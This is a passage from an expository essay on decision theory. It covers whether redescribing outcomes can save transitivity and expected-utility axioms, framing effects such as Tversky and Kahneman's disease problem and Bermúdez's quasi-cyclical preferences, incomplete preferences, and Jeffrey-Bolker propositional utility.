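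The argument establishes that the axioms alone forbid no pattern of choices, but they still rule out some combinations of choices and non-practical preferences. If Maurice is in fact indifferent between the two evenings at home, he has contradicted himself, and a moderate Humean can tell him so without forbidding any single preference.

The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether non-practical preferences are real. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, it is hard to see how anyone could have a preference between two things that nobody could choose between, and Broome seems to be right. But if a preference is a kind of judgement, Maurice can easily form one by considering whether he would mind an evening at home less if it didn't make him a coward. Savage's theory already assumes such preferences, since it requires people to rank options like the one that delivers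 "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day.

### Asking Maurice

Dreier defended moderate Humeanism along these lines. In the decision theorist Lara Buchak's formulation of his rule, two outcomes are different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. To apply it, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because of what staying at home would mean when he could have gone mountaineering. If Maurice hasn't noticed that his preferences are circular, or has noticed and doesn't care, they are irrational. If he does care about cowardice, he should be able to imagine an evening at home that involves no cowardice and find that he prefers that evening to mountaineering. So under this rule, one person can be irrational and another rational even though they make the same choices.

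Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who has the same three preferences as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. She doesn't prefer any sort of evening at home to skiing, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although her preferences seem just as reasonable.

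This seems to show only that we tested the wrong outcome. Mauricette's attitude to Rome depends on the alternative, so Rome is the outcome we should split. Rome without homesickness should then be better than home for her, and it presumably is. Mamou's other example, Alanis, is like Mauricette except that she would so enjoy the relief of not being homesick that she prefers home-after-turning-down-Rome to skiing. She passes Maurice's test because of that preference, although it isn't what makes her preferences circular. Again, a theorist who asked her about Rome would find the real reason.

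Mamou anticipates this repair and replies that people would have to check every imaginary comparison before they could claim to be rational. If we label each of three options with its alternative, we get six outcomes and 15 pairs, only three of which could be real choices. With ten options, we get 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs, 45 of which could be real choices. But requiring a person's preferences to be consistent doesn't mean requiring her to check them all, just as requiring her beliefs to be consistent doesn't mean requiring her to compare every belief with every other.

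Filipović has a different objection, that the rule is too weak to be useful because Herb satisfies it too. Herb sincerely dislikes Fiat next to Volkswagen and likes it next to Renault. If asked, he will say that he prefers one Fiat outcome to the other, and he will supply whatever other non-practical preferences transitivity needs. Anyone with a circular pattern and matching feelings can do the same.

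But Herb's story doesn't quite hold together. If a high return is all he wants, the alternatives shouldn't matter to him, since a Fiat share pays the same whatever else is for sale. Somewhere in his cycle he then prefers the means to a worse result, which moderate Humeans already call irrational. If he minds the pairing for its own sake, he wants something besides a high return. That makes him eccentric, but moderate Humeans never claimed that eccentric preferences are irrational.

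Filipović also considers a version of Herb who expects Italian car shares to do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. His belief about the shares is at fault, and Hume allowed that we can call a preference unreasonable when it rests on a false judgement.

Dreier's rule is hard to apply in practice because the theorist has to find out what people prefer. Baccelli and Mongin point out that the theorist must establish that the agent can distinguish the outcomes as the theorist does, and also that she ranks them as the theorist supposes. A guest might know which piece of cake it would be polite to take and not care. Asking her would probably settle the matter. But someone who made Allais's choices may not understand the question if asked whether her two zeros on ball 11 are different outcomes, so her answer probably wouldn't settle it. She might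 say that she was afraid of regretting 1B, but that fear could have influenced her in several ways, and the theorist's table shows only one of them.

Baccelli and Mongin nevertheless think Dreier's rule is the best available. They would keep Broome's as a fallback for cases where asking is impractical or the reason is as obvious as in the tea example.

### Wanting things for their properties

Buchak took a third rule from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued in 1991 that people want things because of the properties those things have. For example, one property of going to the cinema tonight may attract someone, while another, that it will disappoint his mother, puts him off. On this rule, two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a property the agent wants or wants to avoid. Maurice wants to avoid being a coward, so for him a cowardly evening at home is a different outcome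 from one that isn't cowardly.

Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this is a separate rule. The properties a person wants are her reasons for her preferences, so a theorist trying to work out those preferences will have to look for the same properties. The two rules can give different answers if the differences cancel out, for instance if Maurice's cowardly evening also came with a better dinner and he was indifferent overall. But his choices would then be the same whether we count one outcome or two.

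Pettit's rule doesn't exclude Herb either, because "offered alongside Volkswagen" is a property, and he dislikes it. But the rule does require the theorist to name the property, which can make a redescription easier to check. If Maurice dislikes being a coward, this should affect more than his choice of holidays. He might be reluctant to back out of a cold swim once his friends are in the water, for example. Herb's dislike of buying a Fiat when a Volkswagen is the alternative lets us predict only that choice.

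### Is it decision theory's job?

Mamou has a quicker answer to Broome: he is relying on the wrong theory. In Mamou's view, anyone who describes a decision problem assumes, usually without saying so, that the description includes everything the agent cares about. If a textbook problem has bets on coloured balls and lists only sums of money as outcomes, the assumption is that the agent doesn't care about the colours. If she does, the description is wrong, and the theory's advice doesn't apply to her.

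We can describe Maurice's holidays with three outcomes or with four. If the three-outcome description includes everything he cares about, his preferences are intransitive and he is irrational. If it leaves out something that matters to him, such as cowardice, we should use the four-outcome description, and he is consistent. We can use decision theory to judge his preferences under each description, but not to determine which description is right. Mamou leaves that choice to a separate theory of representation, which we would apply first. Moderate Humeanism concerns only what comes after that choice, so its lack of a rule about which outcomes to distinguish isn't a fault.

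Mamou separates describing outcomes from choosing between them because otherwise we could never tell whether an inconsistency came from a bad description or a bad decision. The separation is sensible, and it forbids Maurice from counting cowardice only when it excuses him. If cowardice matters to him, he has to include it in every outcome where it occurs.

But someone still has to do the job Mamou has moved elsewhere. Filipović replies that Herb cares about which shares are offered together, so a description that includes everything he cares about will have two Fiats in it, and he passes. A theory of representation could exclude him only by overruling him about what matters, and then Broome's argument would apply to that theory. Mamou grants that a general argument against Humeans might succeed at this earlier stage, and claims only that Broome's argument doesn't refute them within decision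 theory.

### Keeping outcomes coarse

Filipović thinks every limit on redescription will fail in one of two ways. If the agent's own interests determine which outcomes count as different, they determine both how many outcomes there are and how she ranks them, so it is no surprise that the ranking is consistent. If something else determines which outcomes count as different, we need a theory of what people may reasonably care about, and rationality is no longer only a matter of consistency.

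He suggests that we stop distinguishing outcomes by their alternatives. An outcome should be something a person can choose, trade and end up with regardless of what else was on offer. Stealing $100 and being given $100 can still count as different outcomes, because a person could have either whatever the alternatives were. But staying home counts as the same outcome whether Maurice turned down Rome or the mountains. The rule would presumably also exclude "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" as an outcome in Allais's problem.

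Maurice's preferences are then intransitive, and Filipović accepts this. Since they are also reasonable, he concludes that rationality doesn't always require transitivity. When people's reasons depend on which options are being compared, they might do better with another way of choosing. Filipović takes one from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who judges rules of choice by how well they perform in a given environment. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he can take the first one he is offered and stop there, which keeps him from cycling through the options despite his intransitive preferences.

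An advantage of this proposal is that the axioms keep some content wherever they apply, but we now have to decide where they apply instead of how to count outcomes. Filipović would let people have intransitive preferences when their reasons depend on which options are being compared, and that describes Herb as well as it describes Maurice. To excuse one and not the other, he would have to say which of these reasons are good, which is the question Broome's justifiers were meant to answer. Filipović presents the proposal as a brief draft and leaves it to later work to identify the right environments for each rule.

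### Making a redescription earn its place

Baccelli and Mongin think all the rules for telling outcomes apart miss the main problem, because they take each redescription as it stands. Their own test is to develop the redescription with the tools of decision theory. A good one should grow into a theory that covers other cases, which a label invented for one awkward example shouldn't be able to do. The axiom should also require the puzzling choice, not just permit it. In their view, Allais's choices fail the test and Sen's examples do better.

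For the cake, they use Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura's theory of choice under social norms. A norm forbids certain items on each menu, and the person chooses from those that remain. We can restate the contraction property for this setting. Suppose someone picks an item from one menu, and everything permitted on a second menu is also permitted on the first. If the norm permits that item on the second menu, she should pick it there too.

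When there are three pieces of cake, a polite guest may take the small or the medium one, and the guest takes the medium. When there are only the small and medium pieces, the medium is the largest, so a polite guest may not take it and the revised property doesn't apply. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that the redescription now has a place in a proper theory but saves the property only trivially.

However, the theory isn't trivial for other plates of cake. Add a tiny piece to the original three, and suppose the guest still takes the medium one. If we remove the tiny piece again, the medium piece is still permitted, so she has to take it. If she takes the small one instead, politeness won't excuse her. (The theorist does need to know the norm in advance. If she can invent a new one for each menu, she can always say that it forbade everything except what the guest took, and the emptiness objection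 returns.)

The simpler description by rank seems to let us compare the two menus, which Baccelli and Mongin say we can no longer do after redescription. If the items are "smallest", "second-largest" and "largest", then the plate of two contains the second-largest and largest pieces, both of which are also on the plate of three. The guest takes the second-largest piece from three, so the original contraction property requires her to take the second-largest piece from two, and she does. This is the kind of result Baccelli and Mongin were looking for, but it works only if rank is all she cares about, and a guest who also likes cake will care how big the second-largest piece is.

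For the tea, they use another theory of Bossert's, which treats the choice as one under uncertainty. When the host offers only tea, his guest doesn't know whether people take cocaine in his home. Suppose her utility is 10 for tea in a home without cocaine, 6 for staying away, and 0 for tea in a home with cocaine (the numbers are invented). If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the home has cocaine, accepting has an expected utility of 9, so she goes. If he also offers her cocaine, that chance rises to 100%, the expected utility of accepting tea falls to 0, and she stays away.

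Her utilities stay the same, and only her information changes. Baccelli and Mongin again find that the contraction property holds trivially, since "tea" means something different on the second menu. Even so, this is about as good as a redescription gets, because it applies to any choice where the chooser learns something from the menu, and it predicts that she will also stay away if she learns about the cocaine from somebody else.

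The example that comes closest to passing their test is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paradox. In their version, an urn holds one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow. Ellsberg would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets lose in the first choice and both win in the second, so by the sure-thing principle his preference shouldn't change. Ellsberg's reason was that he knew the exact chances for red and for "black or yellow", but not for the other two bets.

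The redescription separates uncertainty about what is in the urn from uncertainty about which ball comes out. Theories of second-order expected utility then deal with them in turn. For each possible urn, we work out the expected utility of the bet. We transform that number with a curved function, such as a square root, and average the results over the possible urns. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, the expected utility for each urn is just the chance of winning. Suppose the two unknown balls are equally likely to be black or yellow, independently of each other:

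| Bet | Two black (1/4) | One of each (1/2) | Two yellow (1/4) | Average chance | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.493 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.803 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 |

The two bets in each choice are equally good when ranked by their average chance of winning. When they are ranked by the average square root of that chance, red beats black and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow", as Ellsberg wanted. Baccelli and Mongin count this as a proper derivation of his choices from a developed theory. But the outcomes are still plain sums of money, so the derivation doesn't depend on splitting them. The sure-thing principle holds for each kind of uncertainty separately but fails for the bets as a whole, so even the most successful rescue of expected utility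 changes the theory.

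## Can the same outcome have two utilities under two descriptions?

A theorist who splits Maurice's evening at home into two outcomes can point to a difference between them, since he turned down a different holiday each time. But people's preferences also change when only the words differ. People rate a medical treatment more highly when they read that 85% of patients survive it than when they read that 15% die from it, though both figures describe the same result. Psychologists call this a framing effect. These people seem to give one outcome two values, but expected-utility theory allows each outcome only one.

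### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman reported the best-known framing effect in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

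| | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is (28%) |
| Second group | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, the other 400 die, so both groups had the same two programmes to choose from. Each student saw only one version, so no student gave inconsistent answers. But 72% of one group chose the programme with the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the other. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

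In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated 13 well-known psychology experiments, including this one, with 6,344 people in 36 samples. It found the effect again, at about half its original size.

A person could switch programmes without inconsistency if she were indifferent between them. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, point out that anyone who counts every life equally would be indifferent, because both programmes save 200 people on average. The switch is a problem only for people who are not indifferent.

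### One outcome, two numbers

Description invariance, or extensionality, is the requirement that preferences stay the same under equivalent descriptions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern didn't need to state it as an axiom because utility is a function on outcomes, and a function gives each outcome one number.

Suppose nobody surviving has utility 0, everyone surviving has utility 1, and 200 people surviving has utility *u*(200). Preferring the certain programme in the first version means that *u*(200) is more than 1/3, and preferring the risky one in the second version means that it is less than 1/3. As with Allais's choices, no utility function fits both preferences.

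Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was that people value gains and losses from a starting point, and that the wording changes the starting point. "Saved" suggests starting from 600 deaths, while "die" suggests starting from none. Suppose the value of saving some number of people is the square root of that number, and the value of losing them is minus the square root. The certain programme is then worth √200, or 14.1, in the first version, and the risky one is worth a third of √600, or 8.2. In the second version, the certain programme is worth −20 and the risky one −16.3. On the scale from 0 to 1, these values become:

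| | "Saved" | "Die" |
|---|---|---|
| Certain programme | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Risky programme | 0.33 | 0.33 |

This predicts what most of the students did, but the survival of 200 people now has two utilities, and we can't calculate the expected utility of any gamble that includes it until we pick a description. A gamble with ten outcomes, each with two descriptions, could have as many as 1,024 expected utilities. We could also describe the result in full as "200 people will be saved and 400 will die", and we can't work out the utility of that description from either of the other two.

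In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) concluded that no single theory could be both an accurate description of how people choose and a standard for how they should choose. A descriptive theory has to include framing effects, and they thought a normative theory has to forbid them. Whether they were right about normative theories depends on why people respond to the wording.

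### When the wording carries information

Sometimes the wording itself gives people information. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish logically equivalent descriptions, each true if and only if the other is, from descriptions that give the listener the same information. A doctor who says that 85% of patients survive a new treatment, rather than that 15% die, may be hinting that patients did worse under the old one. If speakers tend to choose their words this way, a listener who ignores the choice is missing evidence.

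This may be part of why people rate ground beef labelled 75% lean above beef labelled 25% fat. Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth found in 1988 that the label mattered less once people had tasted the beef, as we would expect if they had been using the label to guess what the beef was like.

The two descriptions in the disease problem may not describe the same outcomes. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, while "400 people will die" could mean at least 400. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, argues that if the descriptions aren't equivalent, we can't infer anything about rationality from people's responses to them. In experiments he published in 2014, the framing effect disappeared when the numbers were explicitly exact. Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin reported in 2016 that the effect survived when they removed the ambiguity, so it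 is unclear how much of the original result the ambiguity explains.

Expected-utility theory can handle these cases without modification. The wording changes the listener's probabilities but not her utilities, just as an offer of cocaine changed what Sen's guest believed about her host.

### When people don't notice

People may also give the same outcome two utilities because they don't realize that two descriptions refer to it. Suppose a patient would rather have the best surgeon in town operate on her than Dr Lee, and would rather have Dr Lee than the neighbour whose parties keep her awake. She doesn't know that her neighbour is the best surgeon, so she ranks an operation by the same person both above and below one by Dr Lee.

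We can describe her without giving that operation two utilities if we treat her ignorance as uncertainty. Suppose her utilities are 10 for a top surgeon who isn't her neighbour, 7 for Dr Lee, 6 for a top surgeon who is her neighbour, and 1 for a neighbour who is a mediocre surgeon. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that her neighbour is the best surgeon, the expected utility is 9.96 for "the best surgeon" and 1.05 for "my neighbour". When she learns that they are the same person, both are worth 6, so she picks Dr Lee.

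In *Utility and framing*, Weirich (2010) prefers to change the theory. He makes an option's utility depend on how the agent specifies the option, and revises the laws of utility to match. Framing can then affect what is rational even for someone who reasons perfectly and lacks only empirical information. The change seems unnecessary, at least in the patient's case.

The students are harder to describe this way, because in every possible state where exactly 200 of the 600 live, 400 die. Someone who doesn't see this has the relevant facts but hasn't done the subtraction. Expected-utility theory assumes that people have already drawn all such conclusions. A psychologist therefore needs a different theory to predict the students' choices, but someone advising them can just do the subtraction for them.

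If oversight were the whole explanation, people should change their answers once someone points it out. In *Against extensionality* (2022), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez says that they typically do, citing a 1999 experiment in which showing people both descriptions at once reduced the effect. However, McKenzie and colleagues report more recent findings that people often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to the two descriptions, and that arguments for and against invariance do little to change their minds. These findings are compatible, since a person might tolerate inconsistency that she would avoid in her own answers. But they make it harder to defend invariance by saying that everyone accepts it on reflection.

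### Orwell and the man with the trousers

In *Understanding Action* (1991), the philosopher Frederic Schick argued that to explain what people do, we need to know how they understand the situation as well as what they believe and desire. One of his examples comes from George Orwell's account of fighting in the Spanish Civil War. A soldier ran along the top of the enemy trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire. He later wrote that he had come to shoot at "Fascists", but that a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature.

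Orwell still believed that the man was an enemy soldier, and he still wanted the Fascists to lose. On Schick's account, he had first understood the shot as killing a Fascist but now understood it as killing somebody like himself. Both descriptions were true of the same shot. Schick holds that people act on how they understand events and can value the same event differently under different understandings.

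Seeing the man hold up his trousers seems to have made Orwell attend to a fact he had known all along, that enemy soldiers are human beings. One could object that the trousers were new information, but he presumably didn't care about trousers.

Orwell seems to have had one understanding and then another, so we could say that his utility for the shot fell when he saw the man. His case doesn't yet require an outcome to have two utilities at the same time. To predict what he would do, we would have to know which understanding he had at that moment. Expected-utility theory doesn't help with that, and it has no rule for which understanding he should have had.

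### Agamemnon's choice

Bermúdez's agents understand an outcome in both ways at once and know that it is the same outcome. His main example is Agamemnon, who is leading the Greek fleet to Troy when the goddess Artemis stops the wind. The fleet can sail only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. As Bermúdez reads the story, Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He also knows that to follow Artemis's will is to murder his daughter.

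Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Agamemnon's ranking has a top and a bottom, so it isn't a true cycle, but the top and bottom are the same event. Bermúdez thinks this is possible because "the objects of preference are framed outcomes". He argues that we never choose between bare events, because we can't think about an event without thinking of it in some way.

If Agamemnon ranks framed outcomes, we can give them utilities, say 10 for following Artemis's will, 5 for failing his people and 0 for murdering his daughter. But he has only two options, and if he makes the sacrifice, he both follows Artemis's will and murders his daughter, however he thinks of it at the time. Expected-utility theory tells him to sacrifice her if we use 10 for that outcome and to refuse if we use 0. With Maurice, each evening at home had a single utility once we knew what he had turned down, but here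 we know all the facts and still need to choose a number.

Bermúdez calls these preferences rational because of how people arrive at a decision problem. Savage's theory applies to small worlds, where someone has already listed the options and what matters about them. In real life, people have to work this out, and a rational person should be sensitive to every reason that bears on the choice. He argues that some reasons are nearly invisible except from within a particular frame. A person who looks at a complicated situation from each relevant frame may therefore end up with quasi-cyclical preferences, which "inherit the rationality of the process that generated them". His defense covers only some framing effects. For instance, the frames must be consistent with each other and can't rest on false beliefs.

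### Conflicting reasons

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Bermúdez's article with 27 commentaries, and several commentators argue that he has mistaken a conflict between reasons for a conflict between preferences. In *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, Lau (2022) compares Agamemnon to someone who prefers coffee to tea but turns down an overpriced, watery coffee. The preference for coffee holds only when all else is equal. The same is true of Agamemnon's two preferences, so he can hold both and still have a single preference about the sacrifice itself.

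Weisel and Zultan (2022) say that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that obeying the goddess is worth 12 to Agamemnon, killing his daughter is worth −15, and failing his people is worth −8. Obedience alone is better than failing his people, and killing his daughter alone is worse. But the sacrifice includes both, so it is worth −3 under either description, and he makes it. This is an ordinary trade-off, like paying a high price for a good house. (Weisel and Zultan accept that framing can still affect behaviour by changing how people perceive particular aspects, when they can't separate its effects like this.)

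In *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, Fisher (2022) objects that Agamemnon must be able to think about the sacrifice neutrally, because he knows that both descriptions refer to it. If so, we have no reason to restrict his preferences to framed outcomes.

In *Frames and rationality* (2022), Bermúdez argued that we can't always add up the reasons from different frames in this way. Some reasons lose their force when a person steps back from the frame, so someone who insists on a neutral view will leave them out. This is psychologically plausible, since a father who thinks of his daughter's death as one term in a sum is probably missing something. But Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, points out that this doesn't make preferences themselves relative to frames. It might only mean that some reasons can't influence a preference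 formed neutrally. And if Agamemnon has to look at the sacrifice as a father to appreciate what is wrong with it, he can do so and then form one preference.

Dohrn's main objection is that quasi-cyclical preferences can't guide a choice. His example is Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, who can give himself up to save a man facing punishment for Valjean's offences, or stay hidden and keep supporting a town that depends on him. Valjean spends a night looking at the choice in different ways, which Dohrn agrees is a rational way to deliberate. But if he ends the night with quasi-cyclical preferences, then whichever option he takes, he will know that he prefers the other under some description. Bermúdez considers cyclical preferences irrational because they always leave the agent preferring something else, and Dohrn argues that quasi-cyclical preferences do the same.

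An agent whose preferences conflict between frames could act on whichever frame is most salient at the time. According to Dohrn, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks we should then say that the agent has switched from one consistent set of preferences to another. Dohrn adds that relying on salience leaves the choice to accident. If Valjean could work out which frame ought to guide him, he would no longer need the other preference.

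### Talking oneself out of a marshmallow

Bermúdez also argues that frames help people resist temptation. In a 1975 experiment by Walter Mischel and Nancy Baker, children could have a small treat at once or wait for a larger one. The experimenters prompted some children to think of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" and pretzels as "little, brown logs", and these children waited 13 minutes on average. Children prompted to think of the treats as "yummy and chewy" or "salty and crunchy" waited 5 minutes on average.

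Adults also become more patient when a choice between $5 today and $10 in a month is described as "$5 today and $0 in a month, or $0 today and $10 in a month." Anyone could work out the zeros from the shorter description, so the longer one adds no facts.

In Bermúdez's model, someone prefers an extra drink tonight to a clear head tomorrow, but prefers having resisted the drink to having it. She knows that having a clear head and having resisted are the same outcome. By acting on the second preference, she both maximizes utility and shows self-control.

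Lau replies that if she values having resisted, this was always part of the outcome, and she had undervalued it. Suppose the drink is worth 6, the clear head 5, and the satisfaction of having resisted 2. Staying sober is then worth 7, whether or not she remembers to count the satisfaction. Dohrn agrees that reframing can be a sensible technique, but thinks it works by replacing one preference with another. If she still prefers the drink as well, she hasn't solved her problem. The experiments support the claim that thinking about a reward differently changes what people choose, but they don't show that anyone rationally holds both valuations at once.

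### When neither option is better

The replies from Lau and from Weisel and Zultan work well if Agamemnon knows how much each reason weighs. But he may not know this, and there may be no fact about it. In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie (2022) are sympathetic to Bermúdez's conclusions but think the real problem is the completeness axiom, which requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them.

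A person's values may be imprecise. McKenzie and colleagues describe someone who gives the first attribute of a product between two and three times as much weight as the second. For her, a product that scores 5 on both, written (5, 5), is better than (4, 6), because even at a weight of two, the extra point on the first attribute outweighs the point lost on the second. But (5, 5) is better than (4, 7.5) only if the weight is above two and a half, and she has no more exact weight in mind. She could choose either of these two without going against her values.

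Values can also conflict. Sher and McKenzie use Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who could stay with his mother or leave to fight the Nazis. He should stay as a son and go as a citizen, but he has no principle for deciding between the two roles. Agamemnon may be in the same position as a father and a commander. If a description makes one role more vivid and he acts on that role, his choice depends on the frame, but he hasn't chosen a worse option, because neither was better. Sher and McKenzie also mention Schick's ambiguity between understandings as a possible third source of incompleteness.

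Having no preference differs from being indifferent. Suppose the certain programme in the disease problem saved 201 people instead of 200. Someone who had been exactly indifferent should now choose it under either description. Someone who had no preference might still have none, and their choice could still depend on the wording.

Incompleteness could therefore excuse the students, but it doesn't explain why "saved" makes them more likely to choose the certain option and "die" the risky one. McKenzie and colleagues also note that Bermúdez doesn't apply his theory to simple cases like this one. The students may well have had no settled view about gambling with 600 lives, though the experiment doesn't show whether this is so.

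Incomplete preferences seem to describe Agamemnon better than quasi-cyclical ones, because they capture his being torn without making him prefer each option to the other. They do require changing expected-utility theory. We can replace his single utility function with a set of functions, one for each way of weighing his values that he hasn't ruled out, and say that he prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Each function still assigns one number to Iphigenia's death, however we describe it.

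The theory then offers Agamemnon less guidance, because it permits him either to sacrifice Iphigenia or to refuse. But it still rules out some choices. In some versions of the myth, Artemis accepts a deer in Iphigenia's place. If Artemis had offered him that exchange beforehand, he could not have justified refusing it, either as a father or as a commander.

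## Can utility attach to propositions instead of complete worlds?

Savage's theory requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, even one that assigns the outcome "lemonade in hot weather" to a state in which the day is cold. Broome called this the rectangular field assumption. The outcomes that theorists use to defend Allais's choices make the assumption even harder to accept.

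### Gambles that nobody could offer

Suppose a theorist distinguishes "0, having passed up a sure 100 million" from a plain 0. Savage's theory then asks the agent to rank a gamble that gives "0, having passed up a sure 100 million" on ball 11 and a plain 0 on every other ball. Nobody could offer her this gamble. Whether she passed up a sure fortune depends on the options she had, and the draw can't change those. She also has to compare getting "0, having passed up a sure 100 million" for certain with getting a plain 0 for certain. But if those are her only options, there is no sure 100 million for her to pass up. ("0 with regret" is a little easier to imagine in any state, since people do sometimes feel regret for no good reason.)

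Savage used options like these to measure utilities. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that this part of his proof assumes that each outcome has an option that produces it in every state, although he never listed this among his postulates. Even his own examples don't fit the assumption. In one, a man has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. One outcome is a six-egg omelette, so the proof needs an option that produces a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. In another, a woman is choosing between a tennis racquet and a bathing suit for a picnic. One outcome is "a refreshing swim with friends", so the proof needs an option that provides the swim even if there is no water.

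Gaifman and Liu prove that for problems with finitely many options, events and outcomes, the theory needs only two options that give the same outcome in every state. Say these are a free holiday, with utility 1, and nothing, with utility 0. To find the utility of breaking the sixth egg into the bowl, we look for an event that makes the man indifferent between breaking the egg and winning the holiday only if that event happens. He can make this comparison without imagining a good omelette made with a rotten egg. If he thinks the event is 60% likely, breaking the egg has a utility of 0.6.

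This helps less with the two kinds of zero. A six-egg omelette is possible in one state of the man's actual problem, but "0, having passed up a sure 100 million" is an outcome in Allais's first choice and the plain 0 is an outcome in his second. The agent still has to rank options that she could never be offered together. Dreier argued that this isn't an important problem, and someone who thinks of preferences as judgements may well agree, but anyone who thinks of them as dispositions to choose needs a different theory.

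### Desirability as an average

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a theory that attaches utility to propositions in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its representation theorem the following year. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory uses only propositions, instead of separate states, options and outcomes. Propositions are claims that can be true or false, such as "it rains" or "I leave my umbrella at home". The agent gives each proposition a probability and a desirability, and an option is a proposition that she can make true.

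If two propositions α and β can't both be true, the desirability of "α or β" is

*V*(α or β) = [*P*(α)*V*(α) + *P*(β)*V*(β)] / [*P*(α) + *P*(β)].

This is an average of the two desirabilities, weighted by how likely each proposition is. Take the walker with the umbrella again, with a 40% chance of rain, and suppose she thinks she is as likely to take the umbrella as to leave it:

| | Probability | Desirability |
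|---|---|---|
| Takes it, rain | 0.2 | 7 |
| Takes it, no rain | 0.3 | 7 |
| Leaves it, rain | 0.2 | 0 |
| Leaves it, no rain | 0.3 | 10 |

The desirability of leaving it is (0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = 6, the same as its expected utility before. Taking it still has a desirability of 7. The formula also applies to things she can't choose. "It rains" has a desirability of (0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.4 = 3.5, and "it doesn't rain" has a desirability of 8.5, so she would welcome a dry forecast.

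None of the four rows has to be a final outcome. The value of "Leaves it, rain" might itself be the average of a light shower, worth 2, and an equally likely downpour, worth −2. We could also split the downpour by how far she is from home, and the desirability of leaving the umbrella would still be 6. Savage's theory needs finely described outcomes, but here coarse and fine descriptions appear in the same ranking.

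The theory also lets an option affect the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. How long she lives matters to her, but smoking changes how long she is likely to live, so lifespans can't serve as Savage's states. She can use them in Jeffrey's theory because it weights each lifespan by its probability given that she quits or doesn't.

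The main axiom, averaging, requires "α or β" to fall between α and β in her ranking, or to be level with both if they are level with each other. It is weaker than the sure-thing principle, which the theory doesn't include. A further axiom, impartiality, concerns equal probabilities. Suppose she ranks two incompatible propositions, α and β, level with each other, and ranks a third, γ, differently. If she also ranks "α or γ" level with "β or γ", she must think α and β equally probable, so the two combinations should stay level when any other proposition replaces γ. Jeffrey admitted that impartiality has little appeal of its own: "The axiom is there because we need it".

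### What the agent thinks possible

Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions to which she gives a probability above zero. She can give one to "I get nothing, having passed up a sure 100 million", but not to the gamble in which the ball determines what she passed up, so she doesn't have to rank that gamble. Bolker thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about "events or lotteries" they believe can't occur.

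*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post, calls this feature austerity. It also credits the theory with richness, because the agent can have beliefs about anything she can think about, including her own choices. Savage's agent, by contrast, has no probability for "I will take the umbrella". The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that an agent can't sensibly assign probabilities to her own options while deciding between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have defended the practice.

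Austerity makes it awkward to account for thoughts about what might have been. Once a person is certain that she took 1B, "I took 1A" has probability zero and drops out of her ranking. A commenter on the LessWrong post raised this worry, and the reply gave the example of two rooms, one containing $100 and the other nothing. Someone who walks into the empty room and thinks "I should have gone into the other one" may only be learning which room to try next time. Learning can't fully explain the regret of someone who loses on 1B, because she will probably never have such a choice again. But she can still rank "I passed up a sure 100 million", since that proposition is true. This is enough for the regret redescription, though perhaps not for everything people want to say about the life they could have had.

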